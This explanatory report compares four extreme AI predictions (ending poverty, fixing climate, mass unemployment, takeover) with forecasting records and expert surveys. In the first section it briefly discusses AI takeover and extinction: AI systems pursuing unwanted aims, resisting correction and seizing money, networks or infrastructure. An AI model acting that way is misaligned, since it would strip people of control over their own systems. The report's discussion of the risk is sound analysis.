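# Extreme predictions about AI: ending poverty, solving climate change, mass unemployment and robot domination compared with the evidence

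## The four predictions and what each would have to mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do work that once required human thought, such as recognising images, forecasting demand, or writing text and computer code. Public debate about its effects has come to centre on four predictions: AI will end poverty, solve climate change, put a large part of the workforce out of a job, and take control away from people, perhaps using robot bodies. Several of the people making these predictions run companies that build AI.

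Most people meet the predictions as headlines. The original statements are usually longer, and they carry dates and conditions that rarely survive the retelling.

### What the speakers said

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave the plainest version of the first prediction in December 2025. Replying on X to an investor who was donating to savings accounts for American children, he wrote that "there will be no poverty in the future" and that people would have a "universal high income". He did not say when this would happen or how likely it was. According to the Fox Business article *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, he had put the chance of such an outcome at 80 per cent in Paris in May 2024, and said of the alternative that "we're in deep trouble".

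Musk came closer to giving a date in January 2026, when he told podcast listeners not to worry about saving for retirement "in 10 or 20 years". He also expected AI to surpass the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* quotes the condition he attached to the advice on saving: "If any of the things that we've said are true". In Paris he had said that in the benign case "probably none of us will have a job". But at a White House event in late September 2026 he argued that AI would transform jobs, not destroy them, as Hilotin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk*.

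The climate prediction comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In a blog post of September 2024, he listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that "will eventually become commonplace". He made this depend on "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy", and said that progress would come incrementally. He gave no date for fixing the climate. The only time frame in the passage is for superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than any human, which he thought possible in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, worked out that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days just under fourteen, which gives a range of 2030 to 2038.

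Two years later the energy condition looked harder to meet. When Altman was asked in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 to name his present challenge, he answered "Energy" and described power supply as the main limit on the use of AI worldwide. He hoped that AI would bring a net gain in available energy, The National reported in *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). His view of the general pace of change has also wavered. In the headline of Sina's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of an August interview, he admits that he misjudged several things and says that AI is not changing the world so fast. In December he told a conference in Las Vegas that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

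The job forecast has the most definite numbers. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He presented this as a possibility. In a January 2026 essay, he made a stronger claim about capability, writing that AI would be better than humans "at essentially everything" within a few years if progress stayed exponential, "which is not certain" (both phrases quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

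Amodei then softened his prediction and hardened it again within two months, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*. In May 2026 he argued that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent expands to fill the worker's day and makes each worker about ten times as productive. Employment then holds up only if customers want about ten times the output. In June he published a policy essay warning of "significant enduring job loss" that "may be an intrinsic property of the technology", as quoted by Business Today (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework released alongside the essay, sets out plans for three levels of unemployment: roughly 5 per cent, 10 per cent, and a level without precedent.

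The best-known recent warning of AI takeover is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The book's blurb gives "a timescale of years or decades" for superintelligence. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns*, Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, said in November 2026 that AI could surpass top experts in nearly every field by about the end of 2027, and he gave a 20 per cent chance of humanity losing meaningful control. Extinction is a stronger claim than takeover, because people could permanently lose power to AI systems and all still be alive. Software in charge of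 money, networks or factories might be enough for either outcome, without humanoid robots.

### Statements that could prove false

A forecast is checkable if people who disagree about it can agree beforehand on what would settle it. The table gives one checkable version of each prediction.

| Outcome | Threshold | Date | Who would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ends extreme poverty | Fewer than 1 per cent of the world's people live below the World Bank's international poverty line | 2046, the far end of Musk's "10 or 20 years" | World Bank |
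| AI stops climate change | Net global emissions of carbon dioxide at zero or below, and a ten-year average temperature that no longer rises | 2050 (Altman gave no date) | Global Carbon Project for emissions, World Meteorological Organization for temperature |
| AI causes mass unemployment in the United States | Unemployment above 10 per cent for at least two years running, with the largest rises in the occupations most exposed to AI | Beginning by May 2030, the end of Amodei's five years | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
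| AI systems take control that people cannot take back | AI systems hold infrastructure, weapons or money that a major state has tried for a year to recover, without success | Within ten years of the first superintelligence (Yudkowsky and Soares give no date) | No statistical office; government AI institutes and incident investigators come closest |

Some of these thresholds are easier to meet than the predictions themselves. A world without extreme poverty, for example, could still be far from universal high income. Each outcome could also happen without AI, as extreme poverty fell for decades before chatbots came into use. A full test therefore has to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which is far easier for some of the four predictions than for others. To study employment, economists can compare occupations in which AI could do many of the tasks with occupations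 in which it could do few, but there is no similar comparison group for the world's climate.

The unemployment threshold includes a duration because short spikes have other causes. The US rate passed 14 per cent in April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic, and then fell quickly. It has stayed above 10 per cent for an extended period only in the Great Depression, as Transformer notes in *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

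The unemployment rate can also mislead, so anyone checking Amodei's forecast needs the labour-force participation rate as well. The unemployment rate is the number of people looking for work divided by the labour force, which consists of those people plus the employed. The participation rate is the share of adults in the labour force. If 60 of 100 adults have jobs and 3 are looking, unemployment is 3/63, or 4.8 per cent, and participation is 63 per cent. Suppose 12 of the workers then lose their jobs to machines. If all 12 look for new ones, unemployment rises to 15/63, or 23.8 per cent. If all 12 give up looking, it rises only to 3/51, or 5.9 per cent, but participation falls to 51 per cent.

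The takeover prediction is the hardest of the four to test. It is conditional on someone building a superintelligence, so it cannot fail until someone does, and if the extinction version came true, nobody would be left to record the result. Lin's 20 per cent is hard to test for a different reason, because it is compatible with either outcome. Probabilities like his can only be tested across many forecasts by the same person, which is why forecasters' track records matter.

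Musk's more recent statements are too vague to test. At an investment firm's conference in November 2026 he forecast "universal extremely high income" and a superintelligence that could make anyone a castle "as a side project". IBTimes UK, in *Elon Musk Predicts AI and Humanoid Robots Will Eliminate Scarcity*, found no income figure, timetable or plan for paying people in the quoted remarks. If some 500 million people still live in extreme poverty in 2046, a defender could say that the prediction needs more time. If incomes have soared in America but not risen in Chad, the defender could say that "universal" was not meant literally, or that "high" meant high by the standards of 2026. The same 500 million people, about 5 per cent of humanity, would prove the version in the table false.

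### From capability to impact

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing capability, adoption and impact. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. Adoption is how widely and deeply people and firms use that capability. Impact is the change in an outcome people care about, such as income, emissions or employment. In January 2026 Musk said that "AI can do probably half or more of those jobs right now", referring to work that does not involve "shaping atoms". This is a claim about capability, and it would be false as a claim about impact, since US unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June.

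Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tried to measure the gap between the first two. They started from O\*NET, a US government catalogue that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. For each task, they had a language model play a worker with a chatbot, list the steps, estimate how long each step takes unaided, and estimate how much of that time the chatbot would save. By this measure, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47 per cent of occupations. They then found from Anthropic's usage figures that people were making little use of Claude for 79 per cent of the tasks with large potential savings. Apart from physical work, the main obstacles in the simulations were privacy rules and company systems that the chatbot could not reach.

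The 79 per cent probably overstates how little people use AI, because the workers are simulated and Claude is only one of several AI products. The simulation also leaves out agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and may save more time. Still, the direction of the result is clear enough, and Wan and colleagues warn that exposure, their measure of potential time savings, does not guarantee higher productivity or lost jobs.

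Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no larger increase in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers. He did find weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed roles. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but that forecast does not cover most of the period in Amodei's prediction.

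Extreme forecasts tend to skip the steps between what AI can do and its effects on the world. Musk argues that AI that outthinks humanity will end poverty, but doesn't address who would build the robots, who would own them, or how their output would reach a village without a road. Altman refers to "abundant energy" but leaves out the decades of building power stations and grids it would require. Amodei includes adoption but assumes it will be quick. He told Axios that firms would move from using AI to assist workers to using it to automate their jobs in "as little as a couple of years or less". The takeover argument differs because a system that acts on its own would not have to wait for people to adopt it further. But it would still have to gain power in the physical world, and anyone predicting a takeover has to argue for that step too.

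Wan and colleagues compare Amodei's forecast that AI could enable growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year with that of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, who expects AI to add roughly 0.9 to 1.6 per cent to output over a decade. Growth of 10 per cent a year compounds to about 159 per cent in ten years, about a hundred times Acemoglu's upper figure. Transformer attributes the similar dispute over jobs to disagreement about how capable AI will become and how fast it will spread. A person can agree with Amodei about AI's capability and still agree with Acemoglu about how fast it will spread.

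### Hope and fear on the same premise

The same speakers predict both great benefits and serious harms. Amodei described to Axios a single future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 per cent a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs". Musk's benign scenario of 2024 had no jobs. Altman also warned in his essay on the coming prosperity that wars could break out over AI if computing power stays scarce, and that AI could become a tool for the rich, as heise online points out in *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. He has also said that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there will be "great companies" in the meantime, a remark featured in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman on the dichotomy* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

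The predictions that AI will end poverty and that it will cause mass unemployment both assume that machines will do most work more cheaply than people can. That would make goods cheap, which could help end poverty, but it would also give employers little reason to pay people. Both predictions could come true if the unemployed received a share of what the machines produced, though how that income is shared is a separate question from how much of it there is. Both could also fail if machine labour stays expensive or unreliable outside a few trades. Evidence that AI cannot yet replace most workers should therefore lower confidence in Musk's forecast from 2024 as well as in Amodei's. Musk's newer position, that there will be abundance and plenty of human work, depends instead on machines making workers more productive without making them unnecessary.

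The takeover prediction depends on the same premise and two further conditions. AI that could run an economy without human workers would depend less on human cooperation, but to take over, it would also have to pursue aims that people do not want and resist correction. The climate prediction depends least on this premise. Cheap research and construction would help, but someone would still have to replace the equipment that burns fossil fuel.

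### What the public and experts expect

Most American adults expect AI to reduce the number of available jobs, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited by Transformer. Transformer also cites a survey of hundreds of industry experts, in which 75 per cent expected white-collar job growth to slow or jobs to be lost by 2030. Wan and colleagues, citing Ipsos, the United Nations and Stanford University, write that job disruption is among the public's top concerns about AI.

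Transformer gives neither the exact questions nor precise sample sizes. The wording matters because "fewer jobs" covers both a loss of 1 per cent and a loss of 50 per cent. The expert figure of 75 per cent groups people who expect slightly slower hiring with people who expect a collapse. Neither result shows how many people expect unemployment above 10 per cent, so neither is evidence of wide support for the extreme version.

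### What the speakers stand to gain

All of these speakers have something to gain from being believed. Mint explains in *Will it come true?* that Musk's fortune, about 920 billion dollars in October 2026, consists largely of stakes in SpaceX and Tesla. Tesla is developing humanoid robots. Altman needs investors and electricity. In July 2026, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, he called rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying", as Mint reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. In Abu Dhabi he presented human control over AI as a value that sets OpenAI apart from its competitors. The technology writer M.G. Siegler observed that the loose timelines in Altman's 2024 essay reduce the risk of under-delivering.

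Frightening predictions can also help sell a product, since a warning that it could replace half of all junior staff implies that it is very powerful. Amodei has heard this charge often enough to quote it himself: "You're just hyping it up." Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about 93.5 billion dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games*. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and their institute depends on donations from people who share their concern. Forecasters with calmer views have interests too. The consulting firm McKinsey, whose employment forecasts are moderate, advises companies that want to adopt AI.

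The theory that frightening forecasts are mainly a way to attract investors fits the record only in part. Amodei proposed to Axios a tax of perhaps 3 per cent on AI companies' revenue from their models, and said it was "not in my economic interest". Lin wants AI firms to slow their research to about a quarter of its present pace. ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that AI executives were talking less about disruption and more about shared benefits as their companies prepared to go public. The theory does not easily explain why they would tone down their forecasts at that point.

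A speaker's motive affects how much weight their word deserves, but it does not refute the claim. Whether unemployment passes 10 per cent depends on employers and machines, not on Amodei's shareholding. Testimony is evidence for a claim to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the claim were true than if it were false. If Musk would be equally likely to promise abundance in either case, his promise should not move a listener's opinion in either direction. Other people can still check a speaker's arguments and data without trusting the speaker.

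## How past forecasts fared and what expert panels expect now

People have forecast the end of human work since the early decades of computing, and many of those forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened. So are some confident predictions about what AI would not be able to do. Old mistakes can't settle what will happen next, but they give some idea of how forecasters tend to go wrong. That helps in interpreting the expert surveys that now supply most of the moderate estimates about AI.

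### Sixty years of predictions about work

In 1964 a group of American academics, journalists and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson an open memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income. US unemployment was about 5 per cent that year and fell to 3.5 per cent by 1969. The share of adults in the labour force, then below 60 per cent, kept rising until 2000, mainly because more women took paid jobs.

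The memorandum set no deadline, but in 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. By 1985 computers could play good chess, but no machine could clean a hotel room or hold a conversation. Simon overestimated what machines would be able to do, but he did not expect mass unemployment to follow, and he argued against people who did.

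An episode of the BBC science programme *Horizon* gave a similar warning in 1978. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) quotes its listing, which said microprocessors would raise productivity "in a way that will cost millions of jobs". British unemployment roughly doubled to nearly 12 per cent by 1984, but the rise is poor evidence for the programme's argument, because those were also years of deep recession, high interest rates and closing heavy industry. Britain later had far more microchips than in 1978 and millions more people in work.

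The best-known number in this debate is 47 per cent, from a 2013 study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, and found that 47 per cent of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. They wrote that these occupations might become automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", but did not forecast how many jobs would disappear by any date. The growth of American employment since 2013 therefore doesn't refute their estimate, though it does refute the many people who repeated it as a forecast that half of all jobs were about to go.

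Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, made a narrower prediction in 2016. He said people should stop training radiologists because software would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software can now match specialists on some kinds of scan in tests. But radiologists also decide which scans to run, discuss results with other doctors and take responsibility for the report, and American hospitals still report that they can't find enough radiologists. Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly.

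Driverless cars are a different case because the obstacle was the driving itself. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers years later than that, in June 2025, in a few cars in Austin with an employee in the front seat. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, which it has added one at a time.

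These cases show that a forecast about employment can fail for different reasons. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, Musk about how soon they would be reliable, and Hinton mostly about what a radiologist's job consists of. The cases can't be used to estimate how often forecasts about machines fail, because people remember them for having failed.

### Predictions that AI would fail

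Sceptics have a poor record too, and theirs is more recent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit, gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament with 172 questions. One question asked about AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent (FRI, 2025). AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

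A single surprise is weak evidence, but most of the surprises have been in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

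Mathematics again gives the most striking example. When the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the problems, which are hard enough to occupy professional mathematicians. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but no plausible correction explains a rise of that size. Although the first score was not a forecast, anyone who concluded from it that research mathematics would remain beyond AI for a decade was wrong within a year and a half.

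The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *How well can large language models predict the future?* cites a podcast on which the statistician Nate Silver said that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Cowen's estimate looks closer. In July 2026 FRI found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its own benchmark. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public contest in forecasting current events, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he wrote that they were now close.

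Some of those who follow this contest have a commercial interest in it. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, and Good Judgment's business is human superforecasting. After FRI summarised a survey in February 2026 on when AI would beat superforecasters, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for the respondents' answers.

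AI systems also still seem to lag on conditional questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" FRI found about a year ago that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, the specialists interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* still placed them below the top superforecasters on these questions.

Some forecasters who expected fast progress overestimated it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been very roughly 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would stretch to about 51, and the scenario would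 end in the middle of 2029, still far earlier than most expert panels expected.

Sceptics have recently been wrong about AI's test scores, while people who predicted mass unemployment were wrong about employment. Both groups may well keep being wrong in the same way, with AI passing one exam after another while employment figures hardly move. But the figures may also have stayed steady because AI wasn't good enough until recently. The old forecasts don't help decide between these possibilities, because they were all made before AI could do what today's systems do.

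### When experts expect AGI

The case for asking a panel rests largely on the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would come next. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that if experts could differ so much, it was unclear what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock spent the next two decades collecting predictions from specialists and found that on average they did little better than crude rules such as assuming no change. He and Barbara Mellers later identified superforecasters, who do better. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

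Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has no set of long-range forecasts with known outcomes that could be used to check its forecasters' accuracy. Their report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted the report, and researchers at the RAND Corporation directed and checked the work.

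Expert forecasts for AGI have moved much earlier in a short time. In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, with 2,778 respondents, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. The median for full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap between 2047 and 2116 to the fact that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because they also report that a change of wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A date from one of these surveys is therefore a rough indication at best. The shift towards earlier dates is more consistent, since prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved earlier and now centre on the 2030s.

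LEAP's panel is slightly more cautious than the researchers. In spring 2026 its experts gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, if AGI did arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Quoting 2050 without that condition overstates the experts' confidence, because the typical expert gave AGI only a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of arriving by 2050. AGI here meant AI that could beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could fall short of it and still change a great many jobs.

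The same panel does expect AI to advance. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Yet the great majority of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. Given the panel's record on benchmarks, AI could progress faster than these forecasts suggest.

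### Five groups and three futures

The dates don't show how AGI would affect an economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on that question, which ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Tetlock is a co-author. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

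Karger and colleagues first described three levels of AI capability in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a good assistant. It writes a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
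- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

A capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as a human. Adoption was not required, so a respondent could choose the rapid scenario and still expect most firms to be slow to use AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 and the rapid one 14.0. The company and policy experts, whom the study groups as AI experts, gave the rapid scenario 16.1 per cent, the superforecasters 12.6 and the public 18.1. Respondents were judging which description a panel of experts would pick as the best overall match, so a high probability for a scenario doesn't mean that they expected every item in it. Even the slow scenario assumes a good deal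 of progress, but somebody who expected AI to stall altogether had no better option.

Respondents then made an overall forecast of the American economy, based on everything they believed, and a conditional forecast for each scenario, which assumed that the scenario came about. The table gives the median answers for 2050, with growth averaged over the five years from 2045. For comparison, growth was recently about 2.4 per cent a year, 62.6 per cent of adults were in the labour force in January 2025, and the richest tenth of households held 71.2 per cent of wealth in 2023.

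| Group | Growth per year: overall / rapid scenario | Labour-force participation: overall / rapid scenario | Wealth held by richest tenth: overall / rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% / 5.3% | 59.7% / 54.0% | 75.0% / 80.1% |
| Economists and AI experts combined | 2.9% / 4.0% | 59.0% / 55.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 74.5% / 75.0% |
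| General public | 3.0% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 58.0% | 75.0% / 80.0% |

In the paper's abstract, Karger and colleagues write that "experts" foresee growth of around 4 per cent in the rapid scenario. That figure comes from the third row, which combines economists and AI experts. Economists alone forecast 3.5 per cent, and AI experts alone forecast 5.3 per cent.

Economists expected smaller changes by 2030. Their median forecast for growth was 2.5 per cent a year overall and 3.3 per cent in the rapid scenario. For participation, it was 61.0 per cent overall and 59.3 per cent in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues compared the overall growth forecast with nine official and private forecasts. Eight were lower, ranging from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent, and only the White House budget office's was higher, at 2.8 per cent.

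Because growth compounds, the American economy in 2050 would be 25 per cent larger at the economists' rapid-scenario rates than under their overall forecast, a difference about equal to its growth since 2016. But the United States has seen similar numbers before. Growth averaged about 4 per cent a year from 1951 to 1973, labour force participation was last below 60 per cent in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80 per cent of wealth in 1939. None of the five groups gave a median forecast near the 30 per cent annual growth that some economists have discussed as a possible result of advanced AI.

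The economists expected almost nothing unusual in unemployment. Their median forecast for 2050 was 5 per cent overall and 6 per cent in the rapid scenario, while the AI experts forecast 8 per cent in the rapid scenario. All three figures are below 10 per cent, the threshold for mass unemployment. The forecasts for labour force participation are gloomier. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million fewer people in the labour force in the rapid scenario, where participation is 55.0 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent in the slow one. Applied to 270 million adults, that difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which they round down. They acknowledge that the two scenarios might differ in other ways, so the estimate is only an approximate measure of AI's own effect.

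The same caution applies to conditional forecasts generally. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will decline if the Democrats win the next election. The answer could be yes because their policies hurt the economy, or because voters turn to them when the economy is already weak. A conditional forecast alone doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

The economists also explained in writing why they expected highly capable AI to have such moderate effects. Most often they pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of power and chips. Whether AI takes as long to raise productivity depends on bottlenecks.

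### How a calm median can hide a drastic outcome

An overall forecast and a set of conditional forecasts should fit together. The overall average equals the average in each scenario multiplied by that scenario's probability, all added up. With the economists' figures for growth to 2030, which were 2.0 per cent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate and 3.3 in the rapid, the sum is:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 0.77 + 1.23 + 0.46 = 2.46

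After rounding, this matches the economists' overall median of 2.5 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the rule is exact only for averages and these are medians.

The rapid scenario contributes less than half a point to the total because its probability is low. The effect on labour force participation in 2050 is similar. The economists' medians were 59.2, 57.0 and 55.0 per cent in the three scenarios, which gives a weighted average of 57.6. But in the rapid scenario the median economist also saw a one-in-ten chance that participation would be 45.5 per cent or lower. At today's population that would mean about 45 million fewer people in the labour force than now. Replacing 55.0 with 45.5 lowers the weighted average only to 56.2, so a reader who saw just that figure would not know that the calculation included a social upheaval.

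The survey asked for medians, which show even less than averages do about what forecasters expect in unlikely scenarios. An economist might accept the 14 per cent probability but think that rapid AI would bring growth of 30 per cent a year. Her average forecast would jump to 6.2 per cent. Her median, the figure that growth is as likely to exceed as not, would barely change, because 86 per cent of her probability still lies with the slow and moderate scenarios. A modest overall median is therefore compatible with extreme beliefs about the rapid scenario, and critics are right that it can't refute Amodei or Musk.

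The critics' second point is that a group's median does not show its more extreme forecasts. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of at least 10 per cent a year by 2050, the bottom of the range that Amodei has suggested, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected participation of 35.9 per cent or less. That is only eight or nine of the 34 superforecasters who answered, but they were chosen for their accuracy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some respondents with high growth forecasts expected a burst of scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Others doubted that American output would still mean much in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

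The survey partly guards against both problems because respondents also gave a value that they thought the outcome had only a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. For growth in 2050, the median economist gave 5.0 per cent overall and 7.0 per cent in the rapid scenario. Most economists therefore considered double-digit growth very unlikely, even with AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the economists may have relied too heavily on the past, since the survey page displayed historical data prominently. The sample is also a weakness, because only about 3 per cent of the experts contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the group chosen for being well known. Reweighting the economists by experience and region made little difference, but no reweighting can correct for opinions that made people more or less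 willing to take part.

### Would the answers be different now?

The survey closed before AI systems matched superforecasters and before GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath. Opinion was already shifting by February 2026, when LEAP put an abridged version of the same questions to its own panel. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 20 per cent, twice the figure in the main survey, and the superforecasters gave it 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey. The two panels had different members, which may explain some of the change. The summer's results have very likely pushed the probability higher still.

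Giving the rapid scenario a higher probability would raise the growth forecast only slightly. If economists now gave it 28 per cent, double their earlier average, and reduced the other two scenarios in proportion, the weighted sum for growth to 2030 would rise from about 2.5 to 2.6 per cent. For a much larger rise, economists would also have to expect rapid AI to have a greater effect on growth than they did before, and in February they did not. LEAP's economists gave a median of 3.0 per cent for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario, slightly below the main survey's 3.3, and the same 55.0 per cent for participation in 2050.

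A newer, less precise poll had similar results. In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked prominent American economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. According to Chicago Booth Review, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 per cent agreed, with answers weighted by confidence. "It is too early to know," wrote Aaron Edlin of Berkeley, adding that past innovations had not substantially raised unemployment but that "this time could be different". More than half of the panel, however, agreed that AI would hurt the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers.

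### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that some people forecast upheaval and others business as usual mainly because they disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive soon: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this idea by splitting the spread in forecasts into parts.

Some of the spread comes from each person's own uncertainty, and the rest comes from disagreement between people. They may disagree about how likely the rapid scenario is, or about what would happen to the economy in each scenario. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters who have similar views about the economy, one of whom gives rapid AI a 40 per cent chance and the other 10 per cent. In that example, disagreement about AI's progress makes up 11 per cent of the total spread, and disagreement about its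 effects makes up 3 per cent.

The real economists showed the opposite pattern. For growth in 2030, disagreement about progress accounted for 0.3 per cent of the spread and disagreement about effects for 16.1 per cent. Nearly all the rest was individual uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement played a larger role in LEAP, accounting for about half of the variation across all questions, but they did not separate disagreement about progress from disagreement about effects.

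Karger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Each scenario covers abilities ranging from writing novels to washing dishes, so two economists considering the rapid scenario might picture different machines. The method would then count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect was small, because the written answers suggest that most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robots.

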